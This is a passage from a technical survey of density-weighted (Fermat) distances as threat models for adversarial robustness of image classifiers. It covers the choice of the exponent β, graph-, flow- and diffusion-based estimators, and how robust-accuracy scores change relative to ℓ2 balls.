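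When the density changes within the ball, the ball's shape depends on how it changes. It takes a ridge like the band to flatten the ball, and a steady slope only moves it. *Fermat Distances* (García Trillos, Little and colleagues, 2023) plots balls in a square where the density is 1 + x₁, rising steadily from left to right. With β = 1 and a budget of 0.35, the attacker can move 0.42 towards the dense side but only 0.30 away from it. The ball's outline is an exact circle of radius 0.36 whose centre has moved 0.06 to the right, although the paper describes the ball as elongated towards higher density. The outline is a circle because dividing lengths by 1 + x₁ gives the hyperbolic half-plane, a standard curved geometry in which every ball is a displaced disc.

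This limits how well a density-weighted distance addresses the objection that most of the norm ball is empty. If ε·p(x)^β is much smaller than the thickness of the band, the attacker can move in nearly the same directions as in an ordinary ball of that radius, and most of them still lead off the manifold. The distance restricts those directions only when the budget is large enough for the attacker to leave the band.

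### Density depends on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how the images are encoded as numbers. Suppose a brightness value u is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and a second program stores u² instead. In the first encoding, the density-weighted distance from 0 to 0.5 is the same as from 0.5 to 1. In the second, those changes run from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.25 to 1, and the density is higher near 0 because the stored values are crowded together there. With β = 1/2, the density-weighted distance for the second change is now 4.7 times that for the first.

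Ordinary distance also depends on the encoding, since the second change is three times as long as the first in the new encoding. Weighting by density increases the disagreement between encodings, because stretching a region both lengthens the steps across it and thins out the data there. Rotating all the coordinates changes nothing, and multiplying them all by one constant only rescales the budget. The disagreement comes from transformations that stretch some regions more than others, as learned features generally do.

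A change of coordinates can even remove the sparse gap between two classes. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that converts data into a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. If the conversion were perfect, a dataset with a sparse gap between cats and dogs would have a single peak and no gap in the new coordinates. The Fermat distance computed there would no longer penalise a path for crossing from cats to dogs, even though the images and their probabilities were the same. Anyone who states a threat model with this distance therefore has to specify the coordinates along with β and ε.

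Researchers often use learned features because density is hard to model in thousands of dimensions. Sorrenson and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress each MNIST image to ten numbers, then measured Fermat distances between the compressed images. On average, images were closer to the centre of their own class than to the centres of the others. The mean gap in log distance was 2.04 for the digit 1 but only 0.46 for the digit 8, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The researchers suggest that 8 is ambiguous because removing a few pixels can turn it into a 3, 5, 6 or 9.

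A more serious problem for a threat model is that an encoder that reduces 784 pixels to ten numbers must give some different images the same ten numbers. The distance between two such images is zero in the compressed space, so an attacker could switch between them without using any of the budget. A classifier that reads pixels may still give them different labels.

### Choosing β in high dimension

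A fixed β that works in two dimensions can fail badly in high dimensions. Sorrenson and colleagues show this with a standard normal distribution in D dimensions, where each coordinate is an independent Gaussian with variance 1. The density at distance r from the origin is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin. But a typical sample lies at a distance of about √D, because its squared distance is the sum of D squares that average 1 each. The weighted length of a step there is e^(βD/2) times that of the same step at the origin. For β = 1, which they say was the common choice, and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, that factor is about 10^667.

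Geodesics then take an extreme detour. Suppose two typical samples lie in directions at right angles to each other, each 55.4 from the origin. The straight line between them comes no closer to the origin than 39. With β = 1, the computed geodesic runs almost straight inwards, passes within 1 of the origin and runs back out. The density near the origin is enormous compared with the density at the samples, but the region is so small that data almost never fall in it. Most of the geodesic's length lies where there are no plausible inputs, although the distance is meant to keep paths among them.

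Measuring positions in units of √D reveals the repair. With x = √D·u, the cost of a step relative to the origin becomes

$$e^{\beta\|x\|^2/2}=e^{\beta D\|u\|^2/2}.$$

β and D appear only as the product βD, so setting β = 1/D gives the geodesics the same shape in every dimension. A unit of length at a typical sample then counts e^(1/2) ≈ 1.65 times as much as one at the origin, and the path between the two samples above comes no closer to the origin than about 31. Sorrenson and colleagues derive the same rule from the geodesic equation and find that it also holds for bell-shaped distributions with lighter or heavier tails than the normal, and approximately for the heavy-tailed Student-t distribution.

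The rule β = 1/D has a precedent in methods that work directly from data points. These methods join two inputs by a chain of hops between samples, raise each hop's length to a power α, and add up the results. According to Groisman and colleagues, this corresponds to β = (α − 1)/d, where d is the dimension of the manifold. Squaring the hop lengths (α = 2), which Bijral and colleagues trace to a 2003 proposal by Vincent and Bengio, gives β = 1/d. The two rules agree when the data fill the space, but for images d may be far smaller than D.

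The choice of β can determine what the threat model permits. As an invented example, suppose that images lie around a 30-dimensional flat manifold in the CIFAR-10 pixel space, with a Gaussian spread of 0.01 in every direction off it. An attacker starts on the manifold and moves straight off it by 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget. If the weighted distance is scaled to match ordinary length on the manifold, the weighted length of this move is about 10^268 times its ordinary length with β = 1/2, and about 10^16 times with β = 1/30. With β = 1/3,072, the exponent that repairs the geodesics of the normal distribution, the weighted length is only 15% greater than the ordinary length, so the attacker would keep almost the whole ordinary norm ball.

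Raising β helps when empty gaps should count as barriers. Borghini and colleagues sampled 2,000 noisy points from a curve shaped like eyeglasses, where two stretches of the curve nearly touch at the bridge. With an ordinary shortest-path method, paths crossed the gap between these stretches through stray points. As they raised the power α from 1.5 to 3, such shortcuts counted as longer, and the distances came to match those around a simple loop.

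In semi-supervised learning, Bijral and colleagues suggest choosing the power that best predicts held-out labels. *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference* (2012), which studies a closely related distance, warns that a poor choice can cause large errors. For a threat model, held-out labels can show which β groups similar images together, but they are not enough to choose β, because it also determines how far an attacker may move away from the data, and that depends on what real attackers can submit.

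## Estimating the distance from data

The Fermat distance depends on the density at every point and on which of infinitely many paths has the smallest density-weighted length. In practice we have only finitely many samples, such as a training set. An estimator has to use them to estimate the density, or a substitute for it, and then search a manageable set of paths.

### Chains of samples

The simplest method connects each sample to its k nearest neighbours, without computing a density. It weights each connection, or edge, by its Euclidean length raised to the power βd + 1, where d is the dimension of the data manifold. The distance between two samples is the smallest total weight of any chain of edges between them. Dijkstra's algorithm finds this chain by working outwards from the starting sample. At each step, it fixes the distance to the closest remaining sample, then checks whether going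 through that sample shortens the route to its neighbours.

Raising the length of each hop to a power can stand in for weighting by density because samples are closer together where density is high. Among n samples, a small ball of radius r around a point with density p holds about n·p·V_d·r^d of them, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The nearest neighbour is roughly at the radius where this count reaches 1, so p is proportional to 1/r^d, and the weight per unit of length, p^(−β), is proportional to r^(βd). Multiplying by the length of the hop, r, gives r^(βd+1).

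With d = 2 and β = 1, for example, the weight of a hop is the cube of its length. Where neighbours are 0.1 apart, covering a distance of 0.2 takes two hops, with a total weight of 2 × 0.1³ = 0.002. Where they are 0.2 apart, it takes one hop, with a weight of 0.2³ = 0.008. The density in the second region is four times lower and the total weight is four times higher, as the Fermat distance requires.

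Hops get shorter as the dataset grows, so the total shrinks. It approaches a fixed limit only after we multiply it by n^β, and that limit is the Fermat distance times a constant that depends on β and d. A budget measured on an unscaled graph therefore corresponds to a different Fermat distance when the number of samples changes.

Tan and Zang (2026), in *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance*, use such a graph to classify data with few labels. Under smoothness conditions, they show that the probability of an error above any given size is at most

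$$\exp\left(-\theta\, n^{(1-\lambda)/(d+2\alpha)}\right),$$

where α = βd + 1, θ is an unknown positive constant that depends on the size of the error, and λ lies between (α − 1)/α and 1. This sounds like fast convergence, but the power of n is tiny. With d = 2 and α = 4, as in their simulations, it is below 1/40, so ten times as many samples multiply the quantity in the exponent by less than 1.06.

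### Densities from a flow, paths from a score

A normalizing flow, the invertible network f that converts data into a simple distribution π, can supply the density directly:

$$p(x)=\pi(f(x))\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. If f spreads a small region over ten times its volume, the data there are packed ten times as densely as the converted data. Training adjusts f to raise the average log density of the training samples. Sorrenson and colleagues keep the neighbour graph but weight its edges with the flow's density. They cut each edge into equal pieces, multiply each piece's length by p^(−β) at its midpoint, and add up the results.

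Paths on either graph still have to turn a corner at every sample they visit. To smooth them, Sorrenson and colleagues place points φ₀, …, φₙ along the cheapest chain, hold the two ends fixed, and repeatedly update the others in random order:

$$\varphi_i \leftarrow \frac{\varphi_{i+1}+\varphi_{i-1}}{2}+\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[s(\varphi_i)\,\|v_i\|^2-\big(s(\varphi_i)\cdot v_i\big)\,v_i\Big],\qquad v_i=\frac{\varphi_{i+1}-\varphi_{i-1}}{2}.$$

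In this procedure, called relaxation, the average of the two neighbours pulls the path straight. The square bracket is the part of the score perpendicular to the path, scaled by the squared spacing of the points, and it pushes the path towards denser regions. When the two effects balance at every point, the path satisfies the geodesic equation.

Relaxation needs a score, which a separate network can learn from samples alone. We cannot compare the network's output s with the true score, since nobody knows it. But half the average squared error between them differs only by a constant from

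$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\nabla s(x))+\tfrac12\|s(x)\|^2\right],$$

which involves nothing except the network and the data. The trace is expensive in high dimensions, so the team estimates it along random directions.

Differentiating the flow's log density would also give a score, but Sorrenson and colleagues found it too noisy. An estimate can be close to the true log density and still have the wrong slope. They illustrate this by estimating the density of a one-dimensional normal distribution from 1,000 samples, placing a small Gaussian on each. The Gaussian width that gave the best estimate of the log density was too narrow to give the best estimate of the score.

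The score determines the path but not its length. To get a distance, we have to integrate p^(−β) along the relaxed path, which requires a density model.

### Tests against true geodesics

Earlier work had proved that the graph method converges, but according to Sorrenson and colleagues, nobody had compared its results with true distances. They did so on five two-dimensional datasets: a normal distribution, a mixture of three Gaussians, a noisy circle, a noisy spiral, and two interleaved spirals. Each was a Gaussian mixture with a known formula, so they could run relaxation with the exact score and treat the result as the true geodesic. They scored a path φ between x₁ and x₂ by its log path ratio,

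$$\mathrm{LPR}(\varphi)=\log\frac{L(\varphi)}{D_\beta(x_1,x_2)},$$

where L(φ) is the path's weighted length. The ratio is 0 for the true geodesic and about 0.095 for a path that is 10% too long.

In results averaged over 1,000 random paths per dataset, the power-weighted graph improved extremely slowly as the sample grew, even on the plain normal distribution. The flow-weighted graph converged almost as fast as one weighted with the true density. To find the cause, the team tried four other ways of turning nearest-neighbour gaps into edge weights on the three-Gaussian dataset. All four did about as badly as the power weighting, and all four converged quickly once the true density replaced the gaps. The slow convergence therefore comes from the density estimate, not from restricting paths to chains of samples, at least in two dimensions.

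The chains also fail in higher dimensions. Every graph method, including the one that used the true density, deteriorated rapidly in tests with 200,000 samples from a normal distribution in up to 25 dimensions. By a rough calculation, the closest of 200,000 samples to a typical point in two dimensions is about 0.004 away, while two random samples are about 2 apart, so a chain can follow almost any curve. In 25 dimensions those distances are about 3.3 and 7.1, so a single hop covers nearly half the distance between two samples, and no choice of weights can make such a path smooth.

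Relaxation with a learned score stayed accurate throughout, more reliably with β = 1/D than with β = 1. This is encouraging, but a normal distribution is about the easiest case because its true score is −x. The log path ratio also measures both lengths with the true density, so it measures the quality of the route, not the accuracy of the distance a user would report. A threat model depends on that distance, and a flow that estimates density poorly could assign the wrong length to an excellent route.

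The preliminary MNIST trial described earlier ran only on the autoencoder's ten-number codes. The decoded paths between digits looked reasonable, but there were no true geodesics to compare them with.

### Inputs that are not in the sample

A graph gives distances between samples in the dataset, and an adversarial example is not one of those samples. The usual definition starts each path at the sample nearest to the new input and ignores the gap between the two. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues point out in *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* that any score computed from these distances is then constant across all inputs that share a nearest sample, however far away they are. This would be a serious problem for a threat model, because the distance between an original image and its perturbed copy would be zero whenever the original is in the dataset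 and remains the nearest sample to the copy.

Nguyen and colleagues add the missing gap and let the path start from whichever sample q makes the total smallest:

$$D(x',y)=\min_{q}\left\{\|x'-q\|^{\alpha}+D(q,y)\right\}.$$

They use this to detect unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's internal features. Tan and Zang have a similar rule, which connects the new point to its k₀ closest samples, where k₀ is the average number of edges per sample, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. They also add a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the samples with the smallest total edge length, so that no group is cut off. One of their classifiers takes about 12 seconds on 3,000 samples. In their simulations, it did worst at α = 1, where density has no effect, and about equally well at 2, 4 and 8.

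These rules work for classification, but they do little to limit small perturbations. Suppose the original image x is a sample and its nearest neighbour is a distance r away. Every path that reaches x through another sample includes an edge of length at least r. For a perturbation of length δ < r, the direct edge is therefore the shortest path, and the distance is δ^α whatever the local density. At scales smaller than the spacing between samples, the graph produces an ordinary ℓ2 ball of the same size around every image, which is what the density weighting was supposed to replace.

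A few stray samples can also greatly change the distance measured on a graph. In *Fermat Distance-to-Measure*, Taupin and Chazal (2026) moved about √n of the n points in a ring-shaped cloud to form a thin line across it (1% of the data when n is 10,000). The points on the line were as close together as those on the ring, so the graph's shortest path followed the line, and the relative change in distance did not shrink as n grew. A few odd images between the cats and the dogs could likewise create a short path from one class to the other.

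Their remedy replaces p^(−β) with a power of the distance-to-measure, which is how far one has to go from a point to gather a fixed fraction m of the data. For samples, with the common choice of a root mean square, it is

$$d_m(x)=\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|x-X_{(i)}\|^2},\qquad k=mn,$$

where X₍₁₎, …, X₍ₖ₎ are the k samples nearest to x. The new distance is the smallest integral of d_m^q along any allowed path, and q = βd makes it comparable to the Fermat distance. With 1,000 samples and m = 0.05, each value averages over 50 neighbours, so a handful of stray points hardly matters. In the ring test, the effect of the shortcut vanished as n grew.

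This distance is also defined at inputs outside the sample, and it now makes a short step longer where data are sparse. Leaving the manifold still has little effect on the weighted distance per unit of length, though, because d_m can change by no more than the distance moved. If d_m(x) is ten times the length of the perturbation and q = 1, the increase is at most 10%.

Collecting more samples would shrink the spacing between them, but too slowly to help. Taupin and Chazal prove that, for data of intrinsic dimension b ≥ 2, no estimator of the distance they study can have a worst-case error that falls faster than n^(−1/b), where n is the number of samples. At b = 30, halving that bound takes 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as many samples. An estimator that distinguishes small perturbations of photographs therefore has to rely on a model that estimates the density between samples.

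### Distances from a diffusion model

The best-developed models of this kind for photographs are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. To do this, they learn the score of the data at each noise level. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, build a distance from the score. They take its Jacobian J, the matrix that maps a small step v to the resulting change in the score, and define the length of the step as ‖Jv‖, so a path is short if the score changes little along it.

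This distance is closely related to a density-weighted distance but behaves differently at small scales. For a Gaussian cloud in the plane with standard deviation 1 along its length and 0.01 across it, the score changes by 1 per unit of movement along the cloud and by 1/0.01² = 10,000 per unit across it. A small ball is therefore 10,000 times longer than it is wide, whereas a small Fermat ball is round. However, each unit of movement across the cloud adds the same distance no matter how far an attacker has already moved from the data.

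Saito and Matsubara designed the distance this way because they object to paths that favour dense regions. On a C-shaped distribution in two dimensions, a density-based path went from one endpoint to the densest part of the band, followed it, and then left it to reach the other endpoint. Their paths ran parallel to the band. Over 50 pairs of endpoints, the standard deviation of the density along the path was 0.070 with their method and 0.107 with the density-based one. This comparison favours their method because a Fermat geodesic is not meant to keep the density constant.

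Their video test is fairer. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to interpolate between the first and third of three consecutive frames, then compared the result with the real middle frame. On three sets of clips, the mean squared error of their method was 34%, 40% and 53% lower than that of the density-based method. The density-based method also flattened details such as ripples on water. Some of this flattening may come from the choice of exponent, because geodesics of a high-dimensional normal distribution bend strongly towards the centre at β = 1 and much less at β = 1/D. Saito and Matsubara ran the density-based method only at its default settings, so their test does not show how much of the flattening is due to the exponent.

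Neither method measured distances between the images themselves. In an earlier paper, *Image Interpolation with Score-Based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025), Saito and Matsubara report that paths computed at zero noise were poor because the score is too rugged there, probably as a result of the model memorising individual training images. They instead convert both images to a noisier stage, find the path there, and convert the path back.

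Adding noise to the data removes some of the detail that matters most for a threat model. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 makes the cloud above about ten times as thick, and the penalty for moving across it falls from 10,000 times the penalty for moving along it to 100 times.

### When smooth images look likely

A learned density may also be high at images that look nothing like the data. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that flows and other generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles in their training data. According to Saito and Matsubara's summary, Karczewski and colleagues more recently found that image likelihood falls as visible detail rises. The images with the highest density are often too smooth.

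This can happen even when the model is right. A blurred horse could have a higher density than a sharp one even if every photograph in the dataset is sharp, just as a high-dimensional normal distribution is densest at the origin, where samples almost never fall. The Fermat distance between a sharp image and its blurred version would then be small, although blurred images never occur in the data.

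The exponent β determines how much errors in the model's density estimates affect the distance. Researchers usually state image likelihoods in bits per colour value, with lower figures meaning higher density. On CIFAR-10, one bit fewer per value multiplies the density by 2^3072, which halves the weighted length of a step at β = 1/3,072. An error of 0.1 bits per value changes that length by only 7% at the same exponent, but by a factor of about 1,200 at β = 1/30. Exponents large enough to strongly penalise steps away from the data therefore also magnify the model's errors.

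### What can be computed now

From samples alone, we can find nearly optimal paths in two dimensions, and in 25 if the data are normally distributed. We can also compute a path and its length for ten-dimensional codes of digits and for the noisy stages of an image generator, which have tens of thousands of dimensions, but we have no true distances to check these results against. Sorrenson and colleagues leave complex real data and higher dimensions to future work.

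For photographs, the estimator would therefore define a density-weighted threat model as much as β and ε do. Two laboratories would have to share the trained network, its coordinates and its noise level to run the same test.

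## Robustness under a density-weighted distance

To use the Fermat distance as a test, we replace the norm ball in the definition of robust accuracy with a Fermat ball. The score becomes the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point within density-weighted distance ε:

$$\text{RobustAcc}_{\beta,\varepsilon}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x')=y\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D_\beta(x,x')\le\varepsilon\big].$$

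Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, gives one definition of error under attack that covers any distance, and even any rule about which inputs may replace which. We can also state the score in terms of paths. A correctly classified test input counts as robust if the shortest path from it to an input that the classifier labels differently has a density-weighted length greater than ε.

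An attacker can stay within the budget ε without computing a geodesic by adding up the weighted length of each small step, which is its Euclidean length times p^(−β), and stopping before the total exceeds ε. The shortest path to the final input under this weighting is no longer than the path the attacker took, so the input is in the allowed set. Because density scales the weighted length of a step equally in all directions, the ordinary gradient is still the direction that raises the loss fastest per unit of weighted length. The attack therefore starts out like an ℓ2 attack, and its Euclidean steps get shorter as the density falls. Besides the usual ways a gradient attack can fail, it can miss a route that has a shorter weighted length but first goes back towards the data.

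If we scale the density so that its highest value is 1, the density-weighted length of every step is at least its Euclidean length. The density-weighted ball then lies inside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius ε, so a proof of robustness in the ℓ2 ball also covers the density-weighted one. Switching from the ℓ2 ball to the density-weighted ball can therefore raise a classifier's score but never lower it, so a higher score after the switch is not evidence of a better classifier.

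### Path cost, density floor and manifold

People who want an attacker to "stay near the data" could mean any of three allowed sets:

- The path-cost set contains every x′ with D_β(x, x′) ≤ ε, so the density matters at every point along the way.
- The density-floor set contains every x′ within an ordinary distance r of x whose own density is at least τ. The density between x and x′ is irrelevant.
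- The manifold set contains only points on the data manifold, within a distance ε of x along the manifold. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018), also by Dohmatob, calls this the geodesic threat model, for cases where the input space is itself a manifold.

Two bands of data show how much the choice matters. Each band is like the earlier horizontal band, with a Gaussian spread of σ = 0.01, and holds one class and half of the data. Their centre lines are 0.2 apart. We set β = 1/2 and scale the density to 1 on the centre lines.

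From a point on the lower centre line, a path-cost budget of 0.1 allows a move of 0.1 along the band or about 0.032 across it. A density-floor set with r = 0.1 allows almost the same moves if we set the floor at the density found 3σ from a centre line. If we raise r to 0.2, the density-floor set also includes part of the upper band, whose near edge is only 0.17 away. The inputs there belong to the other class, so the test penalises a classifier for labelling them correctly. The path-cost set would include these inputs only with a budget of about 2.7 × 10^8, the path cost of crossing the gap. If a test input x is unusual enough to fall below the density floor, the attacker may not even submit x unchanged.

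The manifold set is much more restrictive. An attacker who can move only along the lower centre line never reaches a decision boundary that runs parallel to it, whatever the budget. If the boundary is at height 0.001, a tenth of σ, the classifier is robust at every point of the centre line, yet it mislabels the 46% of the data in the lower band that lie above the boundary. The path-cost set approaches the manifold set as the band becomes thinner, but at a realistic thickness it still includes points a few standard deviations on either side of the centre line.

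### A boundary close to one band

Now suppose the decision boundary is 0.05 above the lower centre line and 0.15 below the upper one. The classifier is almost perfectly accurate, because only lower-band points more than 5σ above their centre line are on the wrong side. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reach the boundary from almost every point in the lower band but almost none in the upper one, so robust accuracy is 50%.

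The density-weighted cost of reaching the boundary from the lower centre line is

$$2\sigma\int_0^{0.05/2\sigma}e^{s^2}\,ds=0.02\int_0^{2.5}e^{s^2}\,ds\approx 0.02\times 115.6\approx 2.3.$$

With a density-weighted budget of 0.1, the attacker succeeds only from points that are already at least 4.98σ above the lower centre line. These are about one in six million of all data points, and the classifier gets most of them wrong without any attack. Moving the boundary gives the following scores:

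| Height of the boundary above the lower centre line | Cost of reaching it | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.07 | Robust accuracy, density-weighted budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.081 | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 99.996% |
| 0.05 | 2.3 | 50% | 51% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.10 (midway) | 1.4 × 10^8 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9999% |

The ℓ2 test with a budget of 0.1 gives 50% accuracy even for the boundary midway between the bands, and no classifier could do better. We can pair each point in the lower band with the point exactly 0.2 above it. Their ℓ2 balls of radius 0.1 touch, so both contain the input halfway between. A classifier gives that input only one label, which is wrong for one of the two points. Dohmatob extends a result by Bhagoji and colleagues to turn this argument into a general bound. If we can pair up a share q of two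 equally common classes so that the allowed sets of the two points in each pair overlap, every classifier has an error of at least q/2 under attack. He also gives an algorithm that estimates q by matching samples from the two classes, but warns that the number of samples needed generally grows exponentially with the dimension.

Here q is 1 for the ℓ2 ball and practically 0 for the density-weighted ball, because almost no pair can meet within the density-weighted budget. Accuracy and robustness therefore no longer conflict when empty space separates the classes. A smaller ℓ2 budget would also have removed the conflict, since the midway boundary scores 99.9% at 0.07, but density weighting avoids the need to find a budget small enough for the narrowest gap in the dataset. The density-weighted distance across any gap is large if the gap is many times wider than the spread of the data around it.

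A robust classifier can exist even if the space between classes is not completely empty and the distance does not depend on density. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a high-dimensional sphere, with perturbations measured by ordinary distance along the sphere. One class lies in a cap around a pole, and the other is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The classes meet at the edge of the cap, but in high dimensions nearly all of the uniform class lies close to the equator. If the cap ends well short of the equator and its data are concentrated near the pole, few points are near the boundary and a robust classifier exists.

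The last column of the table also shows a weakness of the density-weighted test. It gives almost the same score to a boundary 0.04 from the lower centre line as to one midway between the bands, although a change of 0.04 is enough to move a typical point in the lower band across the nearer boundary. Shamir and colleagues believe that real networks have boundaries this close to the data. If such a boundary is more than about four standard deviations from the data, the familiar adversarial examples no longer affect the score, even though the network is unchanged. Adversarial training inside the density-weighted ball would also barely move the boundary, because the attack would find almost no errors to train on. These limitations are acceptable only if real attackers cannot submit inputs from the empty region.

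The two boundaries can score differently under a larger budget. With a budget of 10, the attacker reaches a height of 0.056, so a boundary at 0.05 scores 50% and the midway boundary still scores almost 100%. But the same budget allows a move of 10 along the band, fifty times the distance between the classes. That move is harmless in this example because the label never changes along a band. In a real dataset, a route of that length through dense regions could easily end at an image of a different class.

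### When the classes overlap

If the bands' centre lines are only 0.02 apart and the boundary is midway between them, the classes overlap and the boundary runs through the densest part of the data. Even the best classifier is right only 84% of the time, because 16% of each class lies on the other class's side.

If we scale the density so that its maximum is 1, the density-weighted length of a step anywhere between the two centre lines is at most 3% greater than its Euclidean length. Density weighting therefore gives the classifier almost no protection. With a budget of 0.005, robust accuracy is about 69% under either distance, and Dohmatob's pairing argument shows that no classifier can do noticeably better. With a density-weighted budget of 0.1, robust accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that always gave the same label would score 50%, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness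 is as severe as it could be under the ℓ2 distance.

There is a detailed theory of this conflict for ℓ2 attacks on two classes. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare a classifier's error under attack with the lowest error that any classifier could achieve without an attack. They call the difference the adversarial excess risk, $\mathcal{E}_r$, where r is the attacker's ℓ2 budget, and they show that

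$$\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{E}_0+B_r\big)\ \le\ \mathcal{E}_r\ \le\ \mathcal{E}_0+B_r.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the excess error without an attack, and $B_r$ is the probability that the classifier gives both labels somewhere in the allowed set around an input. The proof assumes only that each input belongs to its own allowed set, so the same inequalities hold for a density-weighted ball.

The conflict comes from small islands of inputs where a different label is slightly more likely than the surrounding one. A classifier that assigns the surrounding label to an island makes avoidable errors there. A classifier that assigns the island its more likely label needs a boundary around it, and an attacker can then change the predicted label of every input within r of that boundary. If the island is small compared with r, assigning it the surrounding label gives lower error under attack but higher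 error without an attack.

In one example, with n training samples and an attack radius of n^(−1/2), the lowest achievable adversarial excess risk shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/8). If the classifier must also learn the ordinary task at the fastest possible rate, its adversarial excess risk shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/3). The theorem establishes a real conflict between the two goals, but in this example the ratio between the two risks grows very slowly, as n^(1/24). Ignoring constants, the ratio is about 1.8 for a million samples.

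Zhang and colleagues assume that the data density lies between two positive constants, μ₋ and μ₊, throughout the input space. This excludes an empty gap between classes, so their theory does not cover the two separated bands. Under these bounds, a density-weighted ball with budget ε contains the ℓ2 ball of radius εμ₋^β and fits inside the ℓ2 ball of radius εμ₊^β. Using the density-weighted ball therefore changes the constants in their results but not the rates, and the conflict remains. They leave more general perturbation sets to future work. For density-weighted distances, a theory is most needed when the density falls to nearly zero between the classes.

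Requiring robustness can also move the best boundary a long way. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) compares the best decision region under attack with the best one without an attack. Under the paper's weaker smoothness assumptions, the distance between the two regions is at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the farthest the attacker can move a point. For ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, so ignoring the constant, the bound allows the boundary to move ten times as far as the attacker can move a point.

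### Smaller balls around rare inputs

Even where the classes are well separated, a guarantee of robustness at budget ε under a density-weighted distance covers smaller changes to unusual inputs than to common ones, because a small ball around x has an ℓ2 radius of about ε·p(x)^β.

Return to the bands 0.2 apart, but make the lower class 100 times rarer than the upper one. With β = 1/2, every step in the rare band costs ten times as much as the same step in the common band. A budget of 0.1 then gives the attacker much less room around a rare input:

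| | Common class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Reach along the band | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Reach across the band | 0.032 | 0.0093 |
| Clean accuracy with a boundary 0.02 from the centre line | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Robust accuracy with the same boundary | 0.2% | 94% |

The boundary is equally close to the data in both cases, and the classifier makes equally many errors without an attack. It seems far more robust on the rare class only because the attacker is allowed to do less there. The overall score would make this even harder to notice, because it averages over the data distribution and rare inputs have little effect on it.

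A smaller β reduces the effect of density on the radius. Where the density is 100 times lower, the radius is only about 14% smaller at β = 1/30 and about 0.15% smaller at β = 1/3,072. But photographs can differ in density by enough to matter even at β = 1/3,072. Detailed images, which tend to have lower densities, would then have smaller balls than smooth ones, even within a common class.

A rare class can still have a high density, because density also depends on how tightly the data cluster. On a 30-dimensional manifold, halving the spread of a class in every direction multiplies its density by 2^30, or about a billion. That would outweigh the 100-fold drop in density from the class being 100 times rarer.

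At least two repairs are possible. We could compute the distance from the density within the input's own class, which would remove the effect of class frequency but still give small balls to unusual members of each class. Or we could give each input its own budget, r·p(x)^(−β), so that small balls all have roughly the same ℓ2 radius r and moving into sparser regions still uses more of the budget. Individual budgets might, however, let an attacker turn x into x′ but not x′ into x. Nobody appears to have tried either repair or measured the loss of protection on real data.

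### Vulnerable data and successful attacks

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, gives a general framework that includes the path-cost definition. Huang describes a failure of robustness as an escape from the region where the classifier keeps the correct label. The framework starts from a data manifold with a probability distribution on it, a family of paths that the attacker may take, and a gauge. A gauge is any measure of the size of a change that is zero for no change and obeys the triangle inequality. The escape energy of a data point x is

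$$\phi(x)=\inf_{\xi}\ g\big(x,\ \xi_{\text{hit}}\big),$$

where g is the gauge, ξ ranges over the allowed paths from x, and ξ_hit is the point where the path first meets the decision boundary. The data points with φ(x) ≤ ε are vulnerable at budget ε. If the classifier makes no errors on the unaltered data, robust accuracy is one minus their share of the data, apart from points whose escape energy is exactly ε.

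For the path-cost set, g is the Fermat distance and every path is allowed. The manifold set allows only paths that stay on the manifold, but Huang assumes that at least one allowed path leads from each data point to the boundary, and no path along the two centre lines reaches it. The density-floor set is harder to express because an attacker who jumps from one band to the other crosses the boundary in empty space, and the escape energy depends on that first crossing, not on the dense region where the attacker ends up.

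Huang separates two questions that a single attack success rate combines: which data points are vulnerable at a given budget, and whether a particular attack, using local information such as gradients, can get from those points to the boundary. Vulnerable points are on the data manifold by definition, but the attack paths may leave it, so a vulnerable point is not the same as an on-manifold adversarial example. In the two-band example, replacing the ℓ2 distance with the density-weighted one reduces the vulnerable share of the data from half to almost none, but does not change the classifier, its gradients or the route to the boundary.

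Huang also studies how the vulnerable share of the data grows with the budget. In the most regular case, a small increase in the budget raises that share by a proportional amount. The centre lines of the two bands are an exception. Every point on the lower line has the same escape energy, 2.3 for the boundary at height 0.05, so the vulnerable share jumps from zero to half when the budget reaches that value. Huang's growth laws exclude cases like this.

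On the second question, Huang proves that a successful attack's perturbation is at most a constant times φ(x) if the attack progresses steadily enough towards the boundary. The proof assumes that the gauge between two points is at most a fixed multiple of the length of a path between them. That multiple is 1 for the ℓ2 distance, but for the density-weighted distance it must be at least the highest value of p^(−β). Midway between the bands, p^(−β) is about 5 × 10^10, and it grows without limit as the density approaches zero, so the bound is practically useless for attacks through empty space.

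### The missing experiment

No published work appears to train or score a classifier inside a Fermat ball. Several papers come close, but each uses a different distance in the test:

- *Distance Learner* (2022) trains a network to predict how far an input is from the manifold of each class. On concentric spheres and intertwined spirals known as Swiss rolls, it was about as robust as an adversarially trained network and much more robust than a standard one. The attacks used an ordinary fixed radius.
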